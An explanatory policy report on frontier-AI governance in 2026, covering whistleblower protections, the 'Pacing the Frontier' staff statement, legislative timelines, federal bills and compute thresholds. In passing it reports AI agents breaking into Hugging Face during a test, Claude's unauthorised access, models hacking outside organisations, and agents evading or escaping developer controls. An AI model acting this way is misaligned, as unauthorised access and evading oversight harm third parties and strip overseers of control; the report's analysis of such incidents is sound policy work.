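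OpenAI may have had good grounds. Disappearing messages can hide either a leak or a proper conversation, and a company that holds valuable model weights needs rules about what staff tell outsiders. But OpenAI did not say publicly which messages had broken which rule, so other employees cannot tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe. An evaluator who has a few days inside a company needs staff to say where to look, so outside reviews would be less useful if staff became more cautious.

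Twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI on 29 October what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that was a reason to fire them. They requested answers by 13 November but had no power to compel a reply because their party was in the minority.

### What whistleblower law protects

A protected disclosure is a report that an employer may not lawfully punish someone for making. Whether a report qualifies depends on who makes it, what it is about and who receives it.

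| | California's SB 53 | EU rules | Proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Signed September 2025, in force since January 2026 | Whistleblower Directive due to cover the AI Act from 2 August 2026 | Introduced 15 May 2025, still in committee in June 2026 |
| Who is protected | Staff who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents; any employee who reports lawbreaking | Employees, contractors and suppliers | Current and former employees, and contractors |
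| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; lawbreaking | Breaches of EU law | Lawbreaking; failure to respond to a substantial danger |
| Who may receive it | The attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company with authority to act | The company or a competent authority, such as the AI Office | Congress, the Justice Department or the employer |

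SB 53 makes it easier for fired employees to prove retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues describe a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation. Under the statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1*, employees have to show only that retaliation for a protected report contributed to their treatment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. A court can also order temporary relief, and must consider whether other staff would otherwise be afraid to speak.

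These rights apply only to qualifying reports. An outside evaluator such as METR is not a permitted recipient, so SB 53 would not clearly have protected the OpenAI researchers even if they had passed on evidence of danger. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, legislators also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections before the bill passed. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* treats this exclusion as a serious gap, because AI companies often hire contractors to test their models for dangers.

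It is also unclear who counts as "responsible" for dealing with critical safety incidents. LawAI thinks the term could cover anyone who works on information security, or only a few members of a safety team, and that a court may have to decide. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* argues that the law's dense wording makes its protection look broader than it is.

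Coverage also depends on the employer. SB 53 applies to developers that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model. In January 2026, LawAI identified only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to have done so, so employees elsewhere could not be sure whether the law protected them.

The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53. A lawsuit by the employee is a greater deterrent. The attorney general's office, which receives whistleblowers' reports, has no clear mandate to intervene if nobody has broken the law. It would also need the expertise to check a claim, for example, that a model had escaped its developer's control. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* notes that the office was hiring an AI expert.

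In the EU, people who work with AI providers can use a secure online tool to report possible breaches of the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Confidentiality was their main safeguard until August 2026. The legal guide artificialintelligenceact.eu warns that some member states may be late in extending the EU Whistleblower Directive's protection against retaliation to people who report breaches of the AI Act.

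The US bill has sponsors from both parties, including Republican Chuck Grassley and Democrat Chris Coons. It would cover reports of failures to respond to substantial dangers to public safety, public health or national security, according to the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, explains that whistleblowers would need to act in good faith but would not have to prove that anyone had broken the law. Employees who suffered retaliation could win back their jobs and receive double their lost pay. The Senate referred the bill to committee on the day it was introduced, and LegisLetter's *S. 1792* shows no action in the year after that.

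### A worry about speed

Suppose a researcher thinks her company is developing models faster than its safety staff can test them. The company has broken no law and has followed its own framework.

In California, an employee would need reasonable cause to believe that there was a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A general fear that progress is too fast does not meet this test. A narrower claim might meet it, such as that managers had cut the testing time for an agent that had already got round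 its controls and could attack a hospital network.

Employees can more easily report that a company is rushing when this leads it to break a promise. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks and forbids materially misleading statements about them. Any employee can therefore report that the company skipped a test it had promised to run. The company's commitments determine what staff can lawfully report as well as what the company has to do, so vague commitments leave staff with little to report.

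EU law requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. An employee could argue that a rushed schedule breached that duty, but speed alone is not a breach. The US bill would fit the researcher's worry best because it covers an employer's failure to respond to a danger, though she would still have to identify the danger.

All three sets of rules deal with what one employer has done. Many AI researchers worry instead about several companies that each act lawfully while racing to keep up with the others. An attorney general could do nothing about most of what a report on such a race would describe, so people with this worry have to appeal to governments and the public.

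### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They added that society might need more time, but that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone. Their one-sentence request was for the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

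The AI staff who signed the statement wanted the government to make a slowdown possible in case it became necessary. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) makes clear that they did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. This probably helped the statement attract so many signatures, since people who think a slowdown is urgent and people who doubt it will ever be needed can both want the option.

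The number of signatories grew from 1,134 on the first day to 1,171 shortly afterwards. By 2 August it had reached 1,324, according to the blogger Simon Willison. They included some of the most senior people in the industry:

| Company | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, chief executive; Jared Kaplan, chief science officer; Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann, co-founders |
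| OpenAI | Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist; Mark Chen, chief research officer |
| Google and Google DeepMind | Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind; Anca Dragan, vice-president for AI safety and alignment at Google |
| Meta | Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI; Dawn Song, vice-president for AI research |
| Thinking Machines | John Schulman, chief scientist |

In the statement, companies and their staff jointly asked for help from a government that could bind them all, so it was hardly a protest by staff against management. A chief executive was among the signatories, and OpenAI and Anthropic both officially endorsed it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording.

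Even so, 267 of the 1,134 signatures, nearly a quarter, were anonymous in a copy of the list made on the first day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Some of these signatories may value their privacy or work for a company that had not endorsed the statement. But if so many prefer anonymity when they broadly agree with their employers, fewer are likely to sign a statement that their employers oppose.

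### What followed the letter

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 July | OpenAI and Anthropic endorse the statement; Altman says in a podcast that the industry may have to pace AI development |
| 29 July | OpenAI says it hopes to contribute to work led by the US government; Anthropic welcomes the "broad agreement"; Meta declines to comment; Altman says he has discussed the need to slow down with White House officials |
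| 4 August | Congressman Josh Gottheimer supports the letter and calls for mandatory rules |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns; over the next three days, dozens of members of Congress call for urgent action |
| 12 September | PBS News reports Amodei's view that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk |
| Late September | The White House and leading AI companies agree on a voluntary accord |
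| 30 November | Amodei announces Anthropic's voluntary 14-day waiting period for new frontier models |

Little of this can be traced to the letter. ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports company statements that responded to it directly, but OpenAI had helped write the text and Anthropic's chief executive had signed it, so the companies' support does not show that staff had persuaded them. The Hugging Face incident is an obvious alternative cause for almost everything in the table, and Altman connected it with the need to slow down.

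Altman's account of his talks with the White House included no commitment from officials. The September accord had four commitments, which President Trump called "morally binding". Koch describes the accord as leaving companies to police themselves. This is much less than the international effort the signatories had requested.

The clearest effect on Congress is small. Gottheimer said he supported the letter in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, 2026). In the same statement he cited the OpenAI and Anthropic models that had hacked outside organisations, so he might well have called for mandatory rules without the letter.

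Coxon can just as easily be given too much credit. The News International claims that his resignation brought three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate, Ted Cruz, John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, together behind one bill. But Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reports that Thune was already working on the bill in July and had been "for quite a while". Coxon did not start the bill, though he may have drawn attention to it or hurried it along.

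He did get lawmakers' attention. Reuters found that the reaction was broader than to earlier statements by AI company staff and included lawmakers who seldom join debates about AI. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) describes proposals ranging from a compulsory "kill switch" to a ban on superintelligence. Republican leaders, who controlled both chambers, showed no sign of urgency, and the House had only four working days left before the November elections. Many Democrats spoke of acting in 2027.

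Coxon's resignation seems to have stirred more lawmakers in three days than the letter's more than a thousand signatures had in six weeks. He had given up money, which made him more believable, and his claim was much blunter. Two Anthropic researchers who had not resigned, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed that AI could wipe out humanity, so his resignation and their statements reinforced each other. But Coxon also spoke after the letter and a summer of incidents, and both may have helped him.

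The letter may also make it easier for companies to agree on a slower pace later, though outsiders would struggle to show that it was the reason. Schulman wrote that he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. A company that privately favours a slower pace has little reason to propose one if it thinks its rivals will refuse. After the letter, each company knew that senior people at the others were open to the idea, and knew that the others knew this too.

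### How much power staff have

Frontier AI companies depend on a small number of researchers who are hard to replace and whom rivals would hire. This should give them more bargaining power than most employees. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026) describes researchers who want more say on safety, some of whom have joined public campaigns.

OpenAI's staff showed their power in November 2023. After the board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated him, and he was back within five days. They had leverage because nearly all of them agreed on one simple demand, Microsoft had offered them jobs, and their shares would probably be worth more if they won. Staff who want to slow AI down have less leverage. Their colleagues disagree about how much to slow down and when, and success could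 make their shares worth less. If they leave for a rival, they help that rival go faster.

Employees' shares matter especially just before a company goes public, because those who expect to sell soon have good reason not to alarm investors or resign early. Anthropic filed for a public offering in October 2026. Kokotajlo and Coxon were willing to risk or lose a great deal of money, but oversight cannot depend on many people doing the same. Staff may speak more freely once they have sold their shares.

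Confidentiality usually prevents a researcher who resigns and publicly warns of danger from publishing the test results behind the warning, so listeners have to take it on trust. One senior House Democrat told Axios anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that extreme predictions usually undermine a person's credibility. Stronger legal protection for disclosures to a competent regulator would help, because the regulator could examine the evidence without making it public.

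The employees who speak out also do not represent everyone. Google and Meta together employ well over a hundred thousand people, though most do not work on frontier models. The list of signatories does not show how many people saw the statement and declined to sign. Some will have disagreed with it, while others may have been cautious or too busy. Staff who oppose slowing down have less reason to write an open letter, since their companies are already moving fast.

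The bargaining power that staff have may not last. Managers give in to resignation threats because they need the people who make them, and AI systems are taking over a growing share of those people's work. As a company comes closer to replacing all its research staff, its managers will have less to fear from a walkout, and fewer people will be close enough to the work to notice when something is wrong.

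## How long legislation takes

Staff who worry about a race between law-abiding companies need a measure that binds all of them, which usually means a statute. The first duties under California's SB 53 took effect a year after the bill was introduced, while the EU AI Act took more than four years to reach the same stage. As of early December 2026, the United States had no federal statute on frontier AI.

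| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | China's interim measures on generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 21 April 2021 | 7 January 2025 | March 2025 | 11 April 2023 |
| Adopted | 21 May 2024 (final vote) | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025, amended March 2026 | 10 July 2023 |
| First duties for frontier developers | 2 August 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 15 August 2023 |
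| First enforcement powers over them | 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 15 August 2023 |
| First enforcement action | None publicly known | Possibly the state's suit against OpenAI, November 2026 | Not yet possible | First services approved for public release, 31 August 2023 |
| Proposal to first duties | 51 months | 12 months | 22 months | 4 months |

California sued over the Hugging Face breach ten and a half months after SB 53 took effect, alleging that the breach was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A state can also bring such a claim under older law, so the case may be weak evidence of how well the new statute works.

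### The EU AI Act

The European Commission wrote its 2021 proposal for AI systems with a fixed purpose, such as software that screens job applicants, and did not define general-purpose AI. Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023) describes how negotiators were still struggling with this gap in the last weeks of talks in December 2023. Industry lobbied to keep the models behind products like ChatGPT out of the law. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy jointly proposed that the developers of such models regulate themselves through codes of conduct, but the final text included binding duties.

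ChatGPT came out 19 months after the European Commission proposed the AI Act, so it is fairer to measure the EU's response to general-purpose models from ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The first duties for these models took effect 32 months after that release, and the power to enforce them took effect after 44 months.

Every provider of a general-purpose model must now keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act identifies mainly by a compute threshold, must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the models from theft, and test them, including with simulated attacks. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027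 to comply.

The EU has kept to its timetable for rules on general-purpose models but not for rules on high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. The high-risk rules were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The EU has since delayed some of the key rules, according to *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post that relays New York Times reporting.

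The same post explains why it is unclear whether the Act covered the Hugging Face incident. The Act largely exempts research and testing done before a model's release, and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. Most of them also ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release. The break-in happened three weeks before the Commission gained its enforcement powers, but even with those powers, the Commission might have had no clear violation to pursue.

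### California and New York

California needed two attempts to legislate on frontier AI. In February 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules for frontier AI, this "kill switch" was among the bill's most controversial provisions and went well beyond anything EU negotiators had considered. Industry strongly opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

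A group of experts commissioned by Newsom published a report on frontier AI policy in June 2025, and Wiener used it to expand SB 53 from a narrower bill into a transparency bill. Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after the veto. Its main duties took effect less than six months after they were drafted, partly because California had already spent more than a year arguing about them. The New Republic describes the signing as the end of a years-long lobbying battle.

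Under SB 53, the largest developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model and, normally once a quarter, send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes these repeated duties as a continuous feedback loop. Such a loop suits a fast-moving technology better than a single approval would.

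The final law weakened or dropped some stronger duties. The July 2025 version would have required companies to publish risk assessments of models they deploy internally, which no major developer did at the time (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Under the final law, companies send summaries of those assessments to the state, and the public does not see them. Legislators also added a requirement for outside audits in July but removed it before the final vote.

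New York's legislature was quicker, receiving the RAISE Act in March 2025 and passing it in June. But New York's governor can ask for amendments before signing a bill (MultiState, 2025), and Kathy Hochul signed only in December, after legislators had agreed to bring the bill closer to California's. Legislators introduced the agreed amendment in January 2026, and it became law in March (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, *The new frontier*). New York's duties now largely match California's, but New York sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, adds an oversight office in its financial regulator, and omits California's whistleblower protections.

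New York's legislature took three months to pass the law, and the governor's review and the waiting period before it takes effect will add about 18 more. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face seven months after Governor Hochul signed the law and more than five months before it takes effect.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. Dunne (2026) writes that the three state laws appear deliberately coordinated: California supplied the transparency rules, New York the oversight office, and Illinois a requirement for independent audits that no other US jurisdiction imposes. Only a few companies are currently large enough for the laws to apply to them, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*.

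### Deadlines in hours, laws in years

All of these laws expect developers to report serious incidents within days, and sometimes within hours.

| Rules | Deadline for reporting | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred |
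| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" | The provider learns of the incident |
| EU code of practice, which companies may sign | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The provider learns that its model was involved |

The event that starts the clock, shown in the last column, matters at least as much as the length of the deadline. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July 2026 and told the public the next day. Counting from 20 July, the deadline would have been 23 July in New York, 25 July under the EU code and 4 August in California, so OpenAI beat all three. If the clock had started on 26 May, when an OpenAI team saw the first signs, even California's deadline, the longest of the three, would have passed on 10 June, a month before the attack.

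A reporting deadline therefore does little to shorten the slowest part of that incident, the eight weeks OpenAI took to understand what its staff had already seen. A 72-hour rule also would not have revealed Claude's unauthorised access in January any sooner, because Anthropic did not find it until August.

California also defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if somebody is killed or injured. The other reportable incidents are harm from a catastrophic risk and a model deceiving its developer to get round controls in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk, unless the deception occurs in a test designed to provoke it. The breach at Hugging Face injured nobody, and lawyers could dispute whether the agents' behaviour met the rest of the definition. If it did not, a shorter reporting deadline would have made no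 difference.

### China's four months

China wrote binding rules on generative AI in the time New York's governor took to consider one bill. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published a draft in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT came out. It and six other agencies issued the final version in July, which took effect in August. The rules required all providers to use lawful training data, act against illegal content and report it to the authorities. Providers whose services could sway public opinion also had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Companies began opening approved chatbots to the general public on 31 August.

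These are administrative rules, so no parliament had to vote on them. Chinese regulators had also regulated recommendation algorithms and synthetic media in the preceding two years and could build on those rules. The agencies still softened the text considerably between April and July. The draft would have required providers to guarantee that their training data was true and accurate, which nobody could do for data taken from the open internet. The final version requires them to take effective measures to improve the data's quality.

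The comparison is too favourable to China in one respect. Its 2023 measures deal mostly with what chatbots tell the public, and they exempt technology that an organisation develops but does not offer to the public in China. They would not have covered an internal model like the one OpenAI was testing in July. China showed that a state can regulate a new product within months, but both the harm and the type of rule were already familiar.

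### Attempts to override the states

The US federal government has spent much of its effort on AI deciding whether states may regulate it. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funds from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House recommended a light federal law that would preempt, or displace, state laws on the same subject. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and California's SB 53 remains in force.

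Lawmakers then tried to trade preemption for federal safety rules. A June draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed preempting state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a bill that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

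Safety groups opposed the trade. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and others asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and a federal minimum that states could add to (ARI, 2026). By December the leading bills had moved towards that position. None of the three described below would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

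### Three federal proposals

All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones. They differ mainly in who does the testing and whether a model needs approval.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Lori Trahan, Democrat | Adam Schiff, Democrat | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats; Celeste Maloy, Republican |
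| Stage | First version introduced 23 July 2026; revision outlined 19 November | Introduced 3 December 2026 | Outlined 19 November 2026; discussion draft by 4 December |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators placed inside companies |
| Condition for going ahead | No binding federal safety standard | Approval before release | Government safety standards, with tests before internal or public use |

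The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the bills and requires the least. Its first version set duties according to a developer's size: risk-management frameworks, model cards (short descriptions of a model and its tests), independent audits, incident reporting and continuing assessments of catastrophic risk. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that this version had five original cosponsors and was meant to avoid differing state rules. Trahan's revision drops the override of stronger state laws and adds a category of catastrophic risk for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems train more powerful successors by themselves. The revision also led the bill to lose its Republican lead, Obernolte, who has not formally joined the new version, though Trahan has said they are still talking.

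In September, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) called for independent monitors inside AI companies and a law that would bind every developer, not only the willing ones. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The act would create a licensing system that bars the release of any advanced model without approval.

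The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. Government evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release, which would close the gap that let an unreleased model cause the July incident. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, could also limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow and require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The bill would also carry civil penalties, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

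The SAFE AI Act would make emergency orders to halt a model available almost at once, but Hashim and colleagues report that most of its measures would start only 18 months after enactment. If the President signed the bill on 1 March 2027, which would be very fast, they would begin in September 2028. By METR's 2026 estimates, models' time horizons would grow 18- to 32-fold in those 18 months. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, has said that full recursive self-improvement might arrive in 2027, which would be the year before the rules written to control it took effect.

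No such bill is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September, and that the chairman of the committee responsible expected no vote until 2027. Any bill that has not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January, so sponsors will have to reintroduce even the MONITOR Act, which will then be a month old. Democrats take control of Congress in January, which should help, but they will still need either a two-thirds vote in both chambers or the signature of President Trump, who has called AI safety risks a "hoax".

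### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic had been circulating its own confidential draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. Safety advocates attacked it immediately. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares the draft with the first version of the FRONTIER Act.

The draft required outside evaluators to assess companies for catastrophic risk, but let the evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI objected that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Companies choose and pay their evaluators, and lenient evaluators would have no licence to lose, so strict ones would have little protection against losing customers to them.

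Under the draft bill, blocking a model would have been slow and difficult. The Commerce Department would have had to petition a federal court with its own detailed case that the model was dangerous. The court would have decided every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The bill required the court to weigh the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model available. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out this omission and called himself "viscerally angry" about the bill.

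Like the first FRONTIER Act, the draft would also have overridden the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. It would have gone further by barring state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, which Calvin thought would probably make such orders harder to obtain than they already are. The draft would never have let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Only Congress could have tightened the rules, and it had not yet passed any.

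Hashim credits the draft with good provisions on company security, on models that escape containment and on automated AI research. Involving a court is also defensible, because the Trump administration has already used its powers against Anthropic, and a judge can stop an official from blocking a model out of spite. The critics' stronger objection is that the draft combined this protection with rules no agency could update. A court hearing might take weeks, but an outdated standard could remain in force until Congress passed another law. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

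### Where the time goes

The delays fall in different places in each jurisdiction, so the same shortcut would not work everywhere.

| Stage | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing the text | 32 months | 8 months | 3 months |
| Formal approval or signature | 8 months | Under 1 month | 6 months |
| Grace period before duties | 12 months | 3 months | 12 months |
| Further wait for enforcement powers | 12 months | None | None |

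**Drafting** took up a small part of the total time in most cases. Trahan and Obernolte drafted their bill in April 2026 and introduced it in July. Drafting can still cause delay later if the drafters misjudge the technology, as the Commission did when it wrote the AI Act around fixed purposes.

Negotiation took half of the 63 months between the EU AI Act's proposal and its enforcement. The Commission, the Parliament and 27 governments had to agree on a law that covered subjects as different as facial recognition and toys, and the rules for general-purpose models could not pass until the rest was settled. California's second bill moved faster because it dealt with only one subject.

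Lobbying delays regulation even when it only removes a clause. New York's RAISE Act originally required outside evaluation, but legislators dropped the requirement after fierce opposition. California added a similar requirement and then removed it. Illinois enacted the first US audit requirement 16 months after New York's legislators had proposed theirs. CSIS finds that the strictest state bills failed, while those that mostly matched companies' existing practices became law. Copying current practice lets legislators move quickly, but the resulting laws don't require much more safety at first.

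Grace periods give companies time to comply and regulators time to prepare. The EU needed one because providers cannot document a model's training until they know what the documents must contain. New York's year-long grace period is harder to defend because the companies its law covers had to comply with very similar rules in California from January 2026, so most of the paperwork already existed when Hochul signed the amendment in March.

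Hiring may be the least visible delay. The EU did not appoint its 60-member scientific panel on frontier models until June 2026, ten months after developers' duties began. Parekh puts the staff of the Commission's AI safety unit at about 40. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) contrasts the budget of CAISI in the United States, about $10 million a year, with the $2.1 billion that the Food and Drug Administration spends on overseeing drugs. Placing evaluators inside every frontier company would take many more people, who would have to turn down much higher pay from the companies they evaluate. Congress could fund the posts before it finishes the rules, so that hiring overlaps with the grace period.

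### The case for taking time

Discussing the SAFE AI Act, Beyer said Congress must act swiftly and "get it right". These two aims conflict, and there are serious arguments for making laws slowly.

Part of the case for slow legislation is its legitimacy. Elected legislators answer to voters, and a slow procedure gives people outside the capital a chance to object. One proposal was to let the Commission change parts of the AI Act without new legislation. According to Verfassungsblog, this would make the rules easier to update but somewhat reduce their democratic legitimacy, although the Parliament or the member states could still veto a change. People are also more likely to obey a law, and later governments to keep it, if the losing side had a fair hearing.

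Taking longer can also improve a law. If the EU had passed the AI Act within 18 months of its proposal, the Act would have been finished in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, with little or nothing on general-purpose models. Legislators would then have had to start again or apply rules written for systems such as recruitment software to frontier AI. In California, a year's delay produced an expert report and a law that two other states soon built on.

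Laws passed in haste can cause problems that take years to fix. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act within 45 days of the attacks of September 2001, and the National Security Agency later relied on one section of it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that Congress had never authorised this. Congress ended the programme that year, nearly 14 years after passing the law.

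AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) takes a middle position, arguing that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. A duty to publish and follow a safety framework goes out of date more slowly than a list of required tests. But the duty lets the company decide what its framework promises, and Anthropic has shown how far a company can weaken those promises.

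### The reply

People who want faster action can accept most of this and still argue that frontier AI is different. Slow lawmaking works if society can repair the damage done in the meantime. Cities recovered from car pollution, but nobody can recall stolen model weights, and a single AI-assisted attack could kill many people before a legislature held its first hearing.

While Congress deliberates, a handful of companies that nobody elected decide which risks everyone else will bear. It is hard to defend a slow process as democratically legitimate when it leaves those decisions to Anthropic and OpenAI, especially since senior staff at both companies have asked for government help.

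In *Policy can still work on short timelines*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) also reject the idea that legislatures are bound to be too slow. They think Congress can move fast when it wants to, but consider the states more promising. On 18 November 2026, a report commissioned by Newsom recommended giving California the power to cap recursive self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns. The next day, governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work with the legislature on this from January. On SB 53's timetable, such a law would take effect at the start of 2028. To act sooner, legislators would have to pass it as an urgency measure, which takes effect immediately but needs a two-thirds vote in each house.

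Slow lawmaking is easiest to defend for detailed technical duties, which are easy to get wrong and hard to change. The case for it is much weaker for incident reporting, funds for hiring and a temporary power to halt a model, because a legislature can easily reverse these if it regrets them. The SAFE AI Act partly follows this division by making its emergency orders available long before its standards. During the first 18 months, though, the Commerce Secretary would have to decide when to use the power before most of the new testing system existed. A similar lack of evidence kept US workplace regulators from using their emergency power for decades.

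## Compute thresholds, standards and codes of practice

Any law on frontier AI has to define which models it covers in terms a court can apply. Most legislators have used a compute threshold, which is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 operations, while California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set it ten times higher, at 10^26. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the models it had released that year were below the 10^26 threshold.

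### Why laws count training compute

A developer has to reserve thousands of chips for a large training run, so it knows before training starts roughly how much compute the model will take. A law that uses a compute threshold can therefore apply before anyone has tested the model. Two people who count the operations should also get about the same answer, whereas people rarely agree that closely on how dangerous a model is.

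The amount of compute used in training also used to be a good guide to a model's ability. Developers first train a language model to predict text from a huge collection, a stage called pretraining. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains that the model's prediction error falls at a predictable rate as developers add compute and data, and that models with lower error have generally done better on useful tasks. Pretraining on this scale needs scarce chips and a lot of energy, so a threshold covered a few rich companies without imposing paperwork on everyone else.

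The 10^26 figure comes from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Caputo notes that the number was a stopgap until the Commerce Secretary could define something better. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and California put the same number into law that September.

### Estimating training compute

For pretraining, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

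N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameter.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, is a dense model, which means that it uses all of its parameters for every token. It has 405 billion of them, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

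6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

This is nearly four times the EU threshold but well below California's threshold of 10^26. Meta would have had to train the same model on about 41 trillion tokens to reach California's.

Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and N then counts only the parameters used. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold.

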